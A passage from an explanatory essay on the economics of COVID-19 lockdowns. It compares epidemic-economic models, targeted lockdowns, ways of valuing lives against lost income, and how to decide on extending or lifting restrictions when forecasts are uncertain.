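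S and I are the susceptible and infected shares of the population. C is a group's average spending and N is its average working hours. The constants π₁, π₂ and π₃ set how easily the virus spreads through shopping, work and other contact. The economists chose their values so that, at the start, shopping and work each cause a sixth of infections and other contact causes the remaining two thirds.

Each susceptible person decides how much to work and spend, weighing the benefits against the risk of infection. When infections rise, susceptible people cut back, which slows the epidemic and deepens the recession. Infected people no longer need to avoid infection and ignore the harm they do to others, so there is more contact than is best for everyone as a whole. The government can reduce contact with containment, which the economists represent as a tax on consumption whose proceeds go back to the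 public. They then use a computer to search for the sequence of weekly tax rates that gives the highest total welfare.

In the simplest version, people's own caution reduces US deaths from 1 million to 890,000 and increases the fall in consumption in the first year from 0.7% to 4.7%. The main version adds overloaded hospitals and a chance that a vaccine or treatment will arrive:

| | No containment | Best containment |
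|---|---|---|
| Average fall in consumption in the first year | 7% | 22% |
| Peak share of the population infected | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Share of the population that dies | 0.40% | 0.26% |

The best policy saves about half a million American lives, even if no vaccine or treatment ever arrives. It starts with severe containment, tightens it until week 32 and then relaxes it slowly. If the government unexpectedly drops containment after week 12, consumption jumps by about 17%, but infections then rise, causing more deaths and a second, persistent recession. If it drops containment in week 44, when infections peak, both the gain and the loss are smaller.

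The chance of a vaccine has the largest effect on how strict containment should be at the start. When a vaccine may arrive, severe measures are worthwhile from the first week, because infections avoided now may never happen. Otherwise, containment begins at a tax rate of only 4.5% and rises with infections, because the population can become safe only through infection and recovery.

The formula is also why controlling the epidemic reduces output so much in this model. If everyone halves their spending and working hours, infections from shopping and work fall by three quarters. But those settings account for only a third of all infections, so R falls by a quarter, from its starting value of 1.45 to about 1.09. Getting R below 1 at the start would mean cutting all spending and work by about three quarters. Real lockdowns also restricted visits between households, which prevents infections with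 little loss of output. Eichenbaum and colleagues accept that a model in which people could reduce such contacts might show less transmission without a fall in measured output.

They compared the model with US data a year later. GDP fell by 3.6% in 2020, fairly close to the 4.7% fall in the simplest version of the model without containment, but the model missed the size of the winter wave of deaths. The comparison doesn't test the estimated cost of containment, because many states locked down.

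### A planner who chooses the lockdown

Alvarez, Argente and Lippi (2020), in *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lockdown*, leave out individual decisions. A planner chooses the share of people in lockdown at each moment to minimise lost output plus a fixed cost for each death. People in lockdown produce nothing. If a share L of the population is in lockdown, transmission falls to

(1 − θL)²

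of its normal level. The square appears because susceptible and infected people both have fewer contacts. The economists set θ, the effectiveness of lockdown, at 0.5 and admit that they had no hard evidence for this value. With 60% of people in lockdown, transmission falls to 49% of normal.

In the baseline, 1% of the population has the virus at the outset. Lockdown begins two weeks later, covers 60% of people after a month, and then eases gradually until it ends about four months after it began. By then enough people are immune that infections keep falling without restrictions. The policy costs 8% of a year's GDP and saves about 0.8% of the population. Its best length depends heavily on the assumptions:

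| Assumption changed | Best lockdown |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | About four months |
| Fatality rate doesn't rise as infections increase | Essentially none |
| Each death counts half as much | About 50 days |
| Each death counts one and a half times as much | Just over six months |
| Each death counts four times as much | As strict as possible for about eight months |
| No test to identify immune people | Shorter, with a more abrupt end |

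In the second row, lockdowns seem pointless if hospitals can cope, because the economists' planner can slow the epidemic but can't reverse it until many people are immune. Their values imply an R of 3.6 without restrictions, and the strictest lockdown they allow, covering 70% of people, only lowers it to about 1.5. If most people will catch the virus anyway, slowing it saves lives mainly by keeping hospitals from overflowing. This result doesn't apply to lockdowns like England's first, which brought R well below 1.

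In the published version, *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lock-down, Testing, and Tracing* (2021), the lockdown covers almost 50% of people after a month and lasts just under four months. In both versions, a test that lets immune people return to work is worth about 2% of a year's GDP. The published version also finds that testing, tracing and quarantine complement a lockdown.

### A long lockdown and a short one that cost the same

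Caulkins, Grass and colleagues, in *How long should the COVID-19 lockdown continue?*, asked when to start and end a single lockdown if a vaccine arrives after a year. In their model, R is 2.5 at first and 0.8 during the lockdown. It then rises to between 2.0 and 2.5, staying below 2.5 if the lockdown was long because people keep some of their new habits. Only a quarter of people work under lockdown, and some of the suspended jobs don't return before the vaccine arrives (17% after a six-month lockdown). Of the patients who need intensive care, 45% die if they get a bed and all die if they don't.

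With one particular weight on deaths, two very different lockdowns were equally good. The table gives their costs in days of normal national output.

| Loss | Lockdown from day 53 to day 96 | Lockdown from day 4 to day 290 | No lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 206.8 | 38.0 | 269.9 |
| Output lost before the vaccine | 31.9 | 177.9 | 4.1 |
| Output lost during the later recovery | 5.9 | 28.7 | 1.2 |
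| Total | 244.6 | 244.6 | 275.2 |

The long lockdown nearly eliminates the virus and keeps infections low enough for hospitals to cope, but it costs almost half of a year's output. The short one costs about 9% and only flattens the peak, which still greatly exceeds hospital capacity.

A small change in the value placed on each death breaks the tie. If each death counts 10% more, the cost of deaths rises by 20.7 days of output under the short lockdown and by 3.8 under the long one, so the long one is better by about 17 days. If each death counts 10% less, the short one is better by the same amount. A forecast that overstates deaths by 10% under both strategies has the same effect as valuing each death 10% more. Two ministers who agree about the value of life can therefore prefer opposite policies because they trust slightly different forecasts.

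The best length for a lockdown can also depend on when it starts. If it begins on day 44, ending it around day 87 is as good as ending it around day 222, and any date in between is worse. A government that aims for near-elimination but gives up halfway goes through much of the long lockdown without getting its main benefit. With a later start, the short lockdown is better because near-elimination has become too difficult. From day 84 onward, the best choice is no lockdown.

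Planning a lockdown can be a non-convex problem, in which a strategy may be better than every slight variation of it without being the best overall. *A simple planning problem for COVID-19 lockdown* (Calvia, Gozzi and colleagues, 2024) analyses the planner's problem of Alvarez and colleagues in these terms. A government that reviews its lockdown every three weeks and considers only small changes could therefore settle on one strategy without noticing that a very different one would be better.

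Caulkins and colleagues stress the pattern of their results rather than the dates, because their model treats lockdown as either fully on or fully off and ignores age. They also find that a second wave can occur under the best policy, so a resurgence after reopening doesn't prove reopening was a mistake.

This threshold illustrates Lombardelli's concern that epi-macro models are too sensitive to their assumptions. The Economics Observatory replies that officials who don't use the models still make assumptions about how the epidemic and the economy interact, but don't state them. It adds that R also has a threshold, at 1, and that the government relied on R throughout. These points are good reasons to use several models and look for thresholds, but they don't make any single recommended date reliable.

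### Does controlling the virus help the economy?

The Economics Observatory argues that a lockdown that suppresses the virus can help both health and the economy. Fewer infections mean less fear, and studies that account for the level of infection find that lockdown orders themselves reduce economic activity little, if at all. On this view, Britain's first lockdown lasted longer than necessary because it started so late. Eat Out to Help Out, which subsidised restaurant meals in the summer of 2020, was also a mistake, because it spread the virus and probably reduced the hospitality industry's output in the end.

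The comparisons across borders and between Denmark and Sweden support the claim about lockdown orders, but only for spring 2020, when people were most afraid.

Epi-macro models give mixed support to the idea that epidemic control and economic activity don't conflict. In Eichenbaum and colleagues' model, people react to the virus, yet the best containment policy still triples the first-year fall in consumption. In the long run, containment leaves a larger surviving workforce, which adds about 0.14% to output each year. At that rate, making up the 15 percentage points of consumption lost in the first year would take more than a century. In *Optimal Lockdown Policy for Covid-19*, Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2021) adapted the same model to control working hours directly and found a more favorable result, with a short recession followed by a better long-term economy than with no control.

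Both models give much clearer results about ending restrictions too soon. Fu and colleagues advise starting early but consider it even more important not to end too early. The argument that epidemic control and economic activity don't conflict is therefore strongest against starting late and against a reopening that leads to another lockdown. It doesn't show that every additional restriction recovers its economic cost.

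### Countries that eliminated the virus

Australia and New Zealand eliminated local transmission for long periods in 2020 and 2021. They had far fewer COVID-19 deaths per person than Britain or the United States, and most of their shops, schools and restaurants were open for much of that time. At first sight, elimination looks better for both health and the economy.

The milder recessions in countries that chose elimination may have had other causes. Australia and New Zealand are surrounded by sea, could close their borders, and had few infections when they began. Having few infections makes elimination easier and customers less afraid, so it could explain both the choice of strategy and the milder recession. The countries also differed in their industries and in how much their governments spent to support incomes. Closed borders hurt tourism and universities and separated families, and GDP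 measures only part of that harm.

The result also depends on when the comparison ends. Melbourne's long lockdown in 2020 was followed by months of fairly normal life, but Victoria locked down four more times in 2021. A comparison that ends at the start of 2021 includes much of the benefit of elimination but omits the economic cost of defending it against Delta.

Sweden and its neighbours are more alike. Denmark, Norway and Finland had stricter rules than Sweden in spring 2020 and far fewer deaths per person that year, yet their economies recovered about as quickly. This suggests that stricter early control did little lasting economic damage. It is weaker evidence on whether elimination would have been worthwhile, because none of these countries is a clear case of it.

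Near-elimination looks more expensive in the Caulkins model than it was in Australia, for two reasons. First, the virus in the model always returns after the lockdown, so the lockdown has to last almost until the vaccine arrives. Australia could reopen after elimination because it quarantined travellers and traced outbreaks, which gave it a better trade-off between epidemic control and economic activity. Second, the model's lockdown cuts output by about 60%, whereas UK output fell by just over 20% in the second quarter of 2020.

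If both kinds of output loss in the table were a third as large, the short lockdown would lose about 219 days of output and the long one about 107. The two would then tie if each death were weighted at about 20 years of output per person instead of about 60, and 20 is the value Alvarez and colleagues use in their baseline. A more realistic estimate of output loss therefore lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it.

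### When hospitals have room

Other economists see a conflict once infections stay within hospital capacity. Andersson, Erlanson and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Trade-Off Between Economic Activity and Health During an Epidemic*, assume that everyone eventually catches the virus and that the government chooses only how fast it spreads. They also assume that infections harm health only when they exceed hospital capacity, and that a longer epidemic reduces output more. In this model, slowing the epidemic further once its peak fits within capacity reduces output without improving health. The best policy therefore lets infections at least reach capacity. In an example that weights health and output equally, it lets them exceed capacity for a while.

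Andersson and colleagues note that this result may not hold if a slower epidemic infects fewer people in total, if infections do harm even when hospitals have room, or if a vaccine arrives. All three mattered for COVID-19. In Imperial College's simulations of March 2020, the most and least cautious triggers both kept intensive care within capacity, but the most cautious led to less than a quarter as many deaths, with little extra time under restrictions.

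The case for lifting restrictions gets stronger as more people become immune and fear fades, because each extra week prevents fewer deaths and its economic cost can rise. England had probably reached the stage where this justified reopening by the end of its four-week delay in July 2021. Low infections alone are a weaker reason to reopen. They make people less cautious, which raises the economic gain from reopening, but keeping them low gives a government time to respond if R rises above 1.

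### Protecting the old and sparing the young

Critics of broad lockdowns argue that governments could have saved more lives at the same cost by concentrating restrictions on the people most at risk. The best quantitative support for this argument comes from *Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multi-Group SIR Model* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2020), which divides the population into young, middle-aged and old and lets a planner set a different lockdown for each group.

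An early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A multi-risk SIR model with optimally targeted lockdown* (2020), compares policies that each reduce US GDP by 24.3%. Under the best uniform lockdown, 1.83% of people die, compared with 0.71% under the best targeted one. Most of the gain comes from a strict, long lockdown for the old, which reduces infections and allows milder rules for everyone else. Younger groups still face restrictions, so the result doesn't support exempting them.

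Any model of this kind guarantees some gain from treating groups differently, because the planner can still choose to treat them alike. It is harder to tell whether a real government could achieve much of that gain. *Optimally Targeted Lockdown* (Perrotta Berlin, 2020) notes that the economists assume 75% of people comply with lockdown. Old people also depend on carers, and many live with younger relatives. In Austin's simulations, less complete protection of people at high risk more than doubled both the length of the lockdown and deaths.

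A strict lockdown for retired people also reduces GDP only slightly because they produce little measured output, although months of isolation harm them as much as anyone. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their results as "not a literal policy prescription". The results show that extra protection for the old, such as regular testing of care-home staff, is likely to be worth more than the same effort spread evenly across age groups. They do not establish that governments could have carried out a policy that was better for both health and the economy than the lockdowns of 2020.

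Governments can also target lockdowns by place. Ma, Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Optimal Lockdown for Pandemic Control*, used travel data for the 62 counties of New York State to find the cheapest set of local lockdowns that would make infections fall at a chosen rate. At the same economic cost, their policy led to fewer cases than a uniform lockdown. It was stricter outside New York City than inside, even though the virus was much more common in the city. This pattern held under three sets of assumptions about the disease, but each county's strictness varied a lot with the assumptions, so a government confident in targeting by place could still have chosen the wrong counties.

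The most precise restrictions target only infected people. In the model of Eichenbaum and colleagues, a government that knows who is infected can isolate them, and the country has very few deaths and no meaningful recession. The population never becomes immune, though, so the government has to find every case until the virus is gone. In practice, tests miss cases and people don't always isolate, but even imperfect testing improves the trade-off between deaths and economic activity.

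### Which results survive a change of assumptions

Ye, Dezhkam and colleagues (2026), in *From Urban Mobility to Epidemic Dynamics*, compared lockdown calendars using a machine-learning model trained on the movements of 911 people in Singapore from March to August 2020. For each calendar, the model generated how these people would divide their days between home, work, shops and travel. The researchers used these routines to simulate infections and to calculate an index of activity that gives more weight to time spent in industries that produce more.

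The real lockdown started on 7 April and lasted 56 days. In the alternatives, it starts a week earlier or later, or is two weeks shorter or longer.

| Calendar | People infected, of 911 | Change in activity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 305 | – |
| One week earlier | 231 | −2.42% |
| One week later | 368 | −0.01% |
| Two weeks shorter | 325 | +1.06% |
| Two weeks longer | 319 | −2.44% |

Delaying the lockdown by a week adds 63 infections without increasing economic activity, so the original calendar is better than the late one. Starting earlier than the original calendar prevents 74 infections but reduces activity somewhat, so choosing between those two calendars involves a trade-off. A shorter lockdown also involves a trade-off, because it allows more activity but adds 20 infections.

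The last row looks suspect because the longer lockdown starts on the same day as the original, yet more people catch the virus. Changing the calendar also slightly changes the generated behaviour before the lockdown starts, and the study gives no uncertainty ranges, so differences of 14 or 20 infections are too small to rely on. The gap of 137 between the early and late calendars is more convincing.

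This study can't test whether fear of infection damages the economy, because infections in it don't affect economic activity. The index also gives no value to time at home, even time spent on paid work, so it overstates the losses a lockdown causes for people who can work remotely. Ye and colleagues present their results as comparisons within a small sample, not as forecasts for Singapore.

These models most consistently support locking down without a long delay. In some, the planner waits a few days or weeks while infections are very rare, but waiting until infections are widespread leads to more deaths in the model of Eichenbaum and colleagues and more infections in the Singapore simulation. Better information about who is infected or immune also helps in every model that includes it. The best length for a lockdown is much less certain. It ranges from zero to about ten months in the model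 of Alvarez and colleagues alone, and depends on how far a lockdown can reduce R, when a vaccine will arrive and how much weight each death receives.

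## Putting deaths and lost income on one scale

Economists usually weigh deaths against lost income using either the value of a statistical life or the quality-adjusted life year (QALY).

### Two prices for the same death

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, or how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay £20 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is £2 million. This is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person. Estimates vary widely. *Optimal shutdown strategies for COVID-19 with economic and mortality costs* (Barlow, Marshall and Tyson, 2021) cites a range of C$2.0 million to C$11.1 million for Canada and uses C$7 million.

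A QALY is one year in full health. A year in poor health counts as a fraction of one, so ten years at 70% quality make seven QALYs. Health services use QALYs to decide which treatments to fund. When the pandemic began, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS, had for years used £30,000 per QALY as its usual maximum. The limit reflects a tight health budget, where money spent on one treatment is not available for another.

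For a newborn with 80 healthy years ahead, the two measures give similar values, because 80 years at £30,000 come to £2.4 million. But most people who died of COVID-19 were old. Miles, Stedman and Heald (2020), in *Living with COVID 19*, calculated from death records for England and Wales that, with normal life expectancy, they would have lived another 10.1 years on average. Many already had diabetes or heart disease, so the researchers also tried a figure of 5 QALYs. At £30,000 per QALY, avoiding such a death is worth £150,000, about a thirteenth of £2 million.

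Iwamoto (2021) argues in *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic* that the value of a statistical life probably overstates the benefit of a lockdown, because it reflects people's attitudes to very small risks and is based on the life expectancy of the whole population. When Barlow and colleagues adjusted their value for age, it fell from C$7 million to about C$2.6 million. That is still far above the British figure, because they valued each year of life at C$170,000, more than three times NICE's limit at 2020 exchange rates.

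### How many deaths a week must prevent

A break-even analysis calculates how many deaths an extension would have to prevent to justify its cost. In an illustrative example, another week of lockdown costs £2 billion and each person who dies loses 8 years of healthy life.

| Value used | Value of one death avoided | Deaths the week must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 per healthy year | £240,000 | About 8,300 |
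| £100,000 per healthy year | £800,000 | 2,500 |
| £2 million per life | £2 million | 1,000 |

A minister who expects the week to prevent 3,000 deaths would reopen under the first valuation and extend under the other two. If each person who died lost only five healthy years, the first two thresholds would rise to about 13,300 and 4,000, while the third would stay at 1,000. The count should include only deaths that the week prevents permanently, because some of the people saved will catch the virus later if it returns when restrictions end.

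According to *Vaccinations versus Lockdowns to Prevent COVID-19 Mortality*, Israel's first lockdown prevented 1,022 deaths and cost $10.5–11.2 billion, or over $10 million per death prevented. The second prevented 1,970 deaths and cost $5.2–6.1 billion, or about $3 million per death prevented. Neither lockdown was worth its cost at NICE's limit, but the second easily was at the $10 million per life that American studies often use. The first vaccination campaign cost about $61,000 per death prevented, so it was a better use of money than either lockdown at any value of life.

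### Three studies of when to reopen

Miles and colleagues compared two policies for the UK over the 13 weeks from mid-June 2020. They assumed that weekly deaths would fall by 30% each week if the lockdown continued almost unchanged. For quick easing, they considered three cases, in which weekly deaths would fall by 10% each week, stay constant or rise by 15%. They assumed that easing would save £100 billion and valued the extra deaths at no more than £14 billion, so they recommended easing. Continuing the lockdown would have been worthwhile only if a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) were valued at £220,000 or more in the case most favourable to lockdown, and £3.7 million or more in the least favourable.

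Barlow and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion for the Canadian province of British Columbia, although they studied the whole epidemic rather than one extension. In their model, vaccination begins after 360 days, and R is 3.3 if nothing is shut. The best policy starts with a shutdown that keeps R close to 1 and eases it gradually, mostly once vaccination is under way. The value of a life has little effect on this result until it becomes quite low:

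| Value of a life | Deaths under the best policy |
|---|---|
| C$7 million | 494 |
| C$3 million | 1,228 |
| C$2 million | 2,214 |
| C$1 million | 20,477 |
| Zero | 64,339 |

As the value placed on a life falls from C$2 million to C$1 million, the best policy changes from controlling the epidemic to allowing a large one and using a mild shutdown to lower its peak. Based on the model's totals, the two policies are equally good at about C$1.6 million a life.

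In *Effect of easing lockdown and restriction measures on COVID-19 epidemic projection*, Shimul, Alradie-Mohamed and colleagues (2021) found that Saudi Arabia would have saved 4,986 lives by staying locked down, but at too high a cost. An epidemic curve they fitted to data from the lockdown predicted about 109,000 cases in total, while one fitted to data up to January 2021 gave 358,000. They attributed the difference to easing, but the lockdown curve might have been wrong even if the rules had stayed in place, so the estimate is weak.

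Shimul and colleagues scaled NICE's limit down to Saudi incomes, which gave $10,000–17,000 per QALY. The extension would have cost about $95,000 per QALY if lockdown reduced output by 10%, and $378,000 if it reduced output by 40%. (The abstract gives the second figure as the cost per life saved, but the results table gives it as the cost per QALY.) The $95,000 estimate is below American limits, which they put at $100,000–150,000, although they say the cost exceeds even those limits.

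### The value of life or the assumed alternative

Miles and colleagues' figures can show how much of the disagreement comes from each assumption. The table gives the value of the deaths that 13 more weeks of lockdown would prevent, for comparison with the £100 billion that easing would save. The last row is an added calculation using the same method, with R at 1.2 and a generation interval of five days.

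| Weekly deaths after easing | Extra deaths | At £150,000 a death | At £2 million a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall by 10% a week | 5,401 | £0.8 billion | £10.8 billion |
| Stay constant | 13,143 | £2.0 billion | £26.3 billion |
| Rise by 15% a week | 45,764 | £6.9 billion | £91.5 billion |
| Rise by 29% a week | 142,500 | £21 billion | £285 billion |

Raising the value of preventing a death from £150,000 to £2 million multiplies the benefit of lockdown by 13. Going from the mildest of the researchers' three courses for the epidemic to the worst multiplies it by 8.5. Even together, these changes leave the benefit just short of £100 billion. But a rise of 15% a week corresponds to an R of only 1.1. With R at 1.2, the benefit of lockdown easily exceeds its cost at £2 million a death, but still falls short at £150,000. The last row probably overstates the danger, because it assumes that neither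 people nor the government would respond as deaths rose.

The mildest course was closest to what happened that summer, because Ziauddeen and colleagues estimated that R in England stayed below 1. Miles and colleagues were therefore right that easing would cause few deaths within 13 weeks, though their comparison stops before the winter wave. Their £100 billion cost is also doubtful, because they attributed two thirds of the expected fall in GDP to the lockdown, far more than the best-controlled comparisons suggest. At £2 billion a week, 13 weeks of lockdown would cost £26 billion, about the same as the benefit in the second row if preventing a death is valued at £2 million.

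In the British Columbia model, about 1.3% of the population dies if the government puts no value on lives and so doesn't shut down, compared with under 0.1% in Miles and colleagues' worst case. The model ignores voluntary caution, and *Are We Better-Off?*, a study of Australia's lockdowns, warns that this inflates the estimated benefits of lockdowns. Even with the higher death toll, a lower value of life could reverse the model's recommendation. If Barlow and colleagues had valued each year of life at NICE's limit, their age-adjusted value of a life would have been about C$0.8 million, low enough for the model to recommend a mild shutdown.

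Iwamoto compared six studies of the 2020 lockdowns in the United States and Britain and found that the values they placed on a life varied more than their estimates of the cost of saving one. Miles and colleagues' lowest estimate for the UK lockdown of March to June was £454,000 per life saved, which exceeded the £300,000 at which they valued a life. *A cost–benefit analysis of the COVID-19 disease* (Rowthorn and Maciejowski, 2020) used £2 million, which would have made the lockdown worthwhile. However, the £454,000 estimate assumes that the lockdown saved 440,000 people. Miles and colleagues estimated that the lockdown cost at least £200 billion, so it had to save at least 100,000 people to be worthwhile at £2 million per life.

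### Five more days in New Zealand

On 20 April 2020 New Zealand's government extended its strictest restrictions, alert level 4, by five days. The New Zealand Productivity Commission's *A cost benefit analysis of 5 extra days at COVID-19 alert level* (2020) estimated that this would save 239 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) and prevent at most 30 deaths, and most likely two. The extension would cost NZ$749 million, including the slow recovery of output afterwards, while the QALYs saved were worth about NZ$8 million at NZ$33,000 each. The commission also assumed that anxiety and depression would cause the loss of 420 QALYs, more than the extension could save.

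A higher value of life could hardly have changed this verdict, because each death prevented would have had to be worth NZ$25 million. A different assumption about what would happen without the extension could have changed it. The commission treated the extension as a way to reduce case numbers for a while, but Steyn, Plank and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *A critical error in a report on lockdown timing risks undermining future* that a small outbreak can die out by chance. Their model, which had informed the government's decisions, suggested that five more days of lockdown could raise the probability of elimination by up to 30 percentage points.

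If failing to eliminate the virus meant another lockdown, the extension could save more income than it lost, even with no value placed on life. The five days included a weekend and a public holiday, so the commission counted them as 3.84 ordinary days. If the extension cut the chance of another lockdown by 30 percentage points, it would save income on average if that lockdown would last more than about 13 ordinary days. With a 10-point cut, the lockdown would have to last more than 38. For comparison, New Zealand had already spent 25 days at level 4.

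In *The effect of incorporating infectious disease dynamics into a social cost–benefit framework*, Hendy (2025) revised the commission's method to include the chance of an outbreak dying out and found that the extension was clearly better. Hendy was one of the 2020 critics, so this is not an independent check. His objection is sound, but it applies only where cases are few enough for an outbreak to end by chance.

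### Objections to a single scale

A single total does not show who bears the losses. Iwamoto notes that the models implicitly assume governments redistribute income to share the burden evenly, whereas the real losses fell mostly on vulnerable people. A waiter's lost £100 counts the same as a banker's, although the waiter may need it for rent. Children were at little risk from the virus but lost schooling, which Miles and colleagues left out of their lowest cost estimate. In British Columbia, the rise in overdose deaths from March to June 2020 exceeded all COVID-19 deaths in those months by over 40%. Barlow and colleagues did not include the overdose deaths because they could not tell how many the shutdown had caused.

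QALYs also give the least weight to people who are already ill or disabled. The New Zealand commission estimated that a rest-home resident with severe dementia lost 0.66 QALYs by dying, worth about NZ$22,000 at its usual rate. Its main calculation, however, used 5 QALYs per death. Many people think the state has a special duty to protect those in care, even if they have few years left. Using the same value for every life avoids this problem but gives no extra weight to a child who would lose 70 years.

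Values based on what people can afford also differ between countries. In *Optimal Lockdown to Manage an Epidemic*, Jagtap and Kandhway (2022) valued a year of life at $350,000 in the United States, $30,000 in India and $467 in Burundi. In their model, the optimal policy for Burundi was almost no lockdown. Low incomes are a good reason to be cautious about lockdowns there, since closing markets can leave families without food, but they don't make a death in Burundi matter less.

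Liberty is even harder to value in money. The commission did not count the fall in road deaths as a benefit because people value the freedom to travel, but it had no figure for that freedom. A column in the NZ Herald objected to judging the whole economy by a limit meant for buying medicines. Jessop, in *Is the lockdown worth it?*, doubts that ordinary cost-benefit analysis suits a national emergency, in which people may accept much greater losses to protect others.

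The usual reply is that every decision implies a price. A government that refuses to spend £2 billion on a week of lockdown that would prevent 1,000 deaths has valued preventing each death at less than £2 million, whether or not it did the calculation. *Cross-Country Comparisons of Covid-19* uses the timing of lockdowns in nine countries to estimate such prices. Refusing to name a figure therefore doesn't avoid the choice. But the implied price is not necessarily a considered judgement, since a government may lock down late simply because it expects few deaths. Accepting that decisions imply a price also doesn't make money the only relevant measure. A government can do the break-even calculation and then decide whether lost schooling or a duty to care-home residents justifies a different choice.

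### Hospital capacity as a limit

A government can also set a limit and look for the cheapest policy that stays within it. Austin did this when it chose triggers to keep COVID-19 patients from outnumbering its intensive-care beds. Rowthorn and Maciejowski calculated the best policy under a similar cap on infections. With a limit, the government doesn't have to put an explicit value on life, and hospitals can report whether they are close to it.

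It makes sense to set the limit at hospital capacity because many more patients die once hospitals are full. In the British Columbia model, overloaded hospitals cause about 56,000 of the 64,000 deaths that occur when lives are assigned no value. *Reducing the basic reproduction number of COVID-19* reaches a similar conclusion for the UK. With unlimited hospital capacity, the costs of a lockdown exceeded its benefits however long it lasted. With limited capacity, the average net benefit was positive for any lockdown ending between November 2020 and October 2021.

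The drawback of a capacity limit is that it ignores deaths that occur while the limit is met. Imperial College's highest and lowest triggers both kept intensive care within capacity, yet the highest led to more than four times as many deaths. Capacity can also fall if hospitals lose staff, and a government may be able to pay for more beds instead of another week of lockdown.

A limit also implies a price for preventing a death. Suppose raising the limit from 300 beds to 310 would let restaurants open earlier, saving £100 million and causing 50 more deaths. A government that keeps the limit at 300 is willing to give up £2 million for each death it prevents. It should raise the limit if it would not pay that much, and check whether a lower limit would be better if it would pay more.

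## Choosing when the forecast may be wrong

A government that has put deaths and lost income on one scale still has to choose before it knows whether infections will surge.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that extending a lockdown by four weeks costs £8 billion. Lifting it now may lead to a resurgence that would cost £40 billion in deaths, illness and new restrictions, and the extension would prevent it. If C is the cost of the extension, L the loss from a resurgence and p its probability, lifting costs pL on average and extending always costs C. The government should therefore lift only if

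p < C/L

Here C/L is 8 ÷ 40, or 20%. If forecasters put the probability of a resurgence at 30%, lifting costs £12 billion on average and extending costs £8 billion. The government should therefore extend, even though a resurgence probably won't happen.

Under this rule, the forecast only has to be on the right side of the threshold. Estimates of 25% and 90% lead to the same decision, while 18% and 22% lead to opposite ones. This may help explain why *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, an international study, found forecasts easiest to act on when they supported yes-or-no or scenario-based decisions and came with an expert's interpretation.

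Extending a lockdown rarely removes all the risk of a resurgence. If four more weeks lower the probability of a resurgence from 30% to 15%, they save £6 billion on average, which is less than they cost, so the government should lift the lockdown. If they only postpone the same resurgence by a month, they save almost nothing. The decision therefore depends on how much the extension reduces the risk.

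### Waiting for better data

The government could also extend by two weeks for £4 billion, look at the new data, and then either lift or pay another £4 billion for the remaining two weeks. If only the full four weeks prevent a resurgence, and the data will show for certain whether one is coming, the government pays £4 billion in every case and another £4 billion in 30% of cases. That averages £5.2 billion, compared with £8 billion for committing to four weeks at the start. The difference of £2.8 billion is the option value of waiting, which is what a government gains by delaying a choice until it knows more, apart from the direct effect of the delay.

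Real data are less reliable. Suppose they are right 80% of the time, whether or not a resurgence is coming. They indicate a resurgence in 38% of cases, and the government pays for the second fortnight. In 6% of cases they miss a coming resurgence, so the government lifts the lockdown and loses £40 billion. The average cost is 4 + 0.38 × 4 + 0.06 × 40, or £7.92 billion, so nearly all of the option value is gone.

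| How often the data are right | Average cost of the best plan that starts with a two-week wait |
|---|---|
| 100% | £5.2 billion |
| 90% | £6.56 billion |
| 80% | £7.92 billion |
| 75% | £8 billion |

If the data are right 75% of the time, a reassuring result still leaves a 12.5% chance of a resurgence. With £4 billion still to pay, the government should lift the lockdown only if that chance is below 10%, so it would extend it regardless of the data. Waiting for data is worthwhile only if they could change the decision, which in this example requires them to be right at least 79% of the time.

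Waiting can be the worse choice even when the data are perfect. If the initial probability of a resurgence is 10%, lifting at once costs £4 billion on average and waiting costs £4.4 billion.

A minister who asks for two more weeks should therefore be able to say what result would lead to reopening. Hospital admissions are a poor measure to use, because during a lockdown they can't show how people will behave after it. Vaccine protection, the main unknown when England postponed Step 4 in June 2021, was a better measure.

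That delay also allowed millions more vaccinations, which would have been a benefit even if nothing had been learned in the meantime. A delay can also give time to add beds or improve testing. Buelens's *Lockdown Policy Choices, Outcomes and the Value of Preparation Time* examines lockdowns partly in terms of these direct benefits.

### Can a government undo a reopening?

The option to lock down again is a common reason for lifting, but a second lockdown takes time and doesn't reverse the infections in between. In the earlier example, R is 1.3 after reopening. The table extends that example to a longer reopening and to a second lockdown that lowers R only to 0.9 because people are tired of restrictions.

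| Time open | Lockdown needed if R falls to 0.8 | Lockdown needed if R falls to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 33 days | 70 days |
| Six weeks | 49 days | 105 days |

A government that reacts two weeks late and then faces public fatigue needs three times as much lockdown as one that reacts promptly and keeps the public's cooperation. *Chasing up and locking down the virus* notes that Caulkins and colleagues later added this kind of fatigue to their lockdown model by making adherence decline the longer the measures last. Fatigue is also a reason not to extend a lockdown, because more weeks now may reduce adherence to the next one.

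Politics can make both choices harder to reverse. Raboisson and Lhermie (2020), in *Living With COVID-19: A Systemic and Multi-Criteria Approach*, warn that governments tend to keep a policy that no longer fits the situation, because changing it invites criticism that they lacked foresight. A prime minister who has promised that a reopening will be permanent will find it harder to lock down again.

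*How to design virus containment policies?* tests repeated closing and reopening in a simulation of Germany's economy and epidemic. Letting infections climb to a high threshold, locking down strictly and then opening fully led to more deaths and a larger loss of GDP than some other policies. The best policies acted at low thresholds, and a weak lockdown that never ended did nearly as well. Switching between extremes also made the economic loss much harder to predict. The result is evidence against planning to reopen fully and close again only when infections are high, but not against planning to act early.

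Some losses from lockdown are also permanent. A firm that fails during an extension does not come back, and a child may never make up the lost lessons. A person with a year to live who spends two months of it without visitors cannot get those months back. If such losses are about to rise sharply, for example because many firms are running out of cash, lifting rather than extending keeps options open.

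An irreversible loss limits how much a government can gain by correcting its choice later, but being irreversible doesn't by itself make the loss larger. The £40 billion in the example already includes the deaths, so adding to it because they are permanent would count them twice. When lifting and extending the lockdown would both cause permanent losses, the government has to compare the size of those losses and ask which ones it could still prevent after the next review.

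### When a vaccine may be coming

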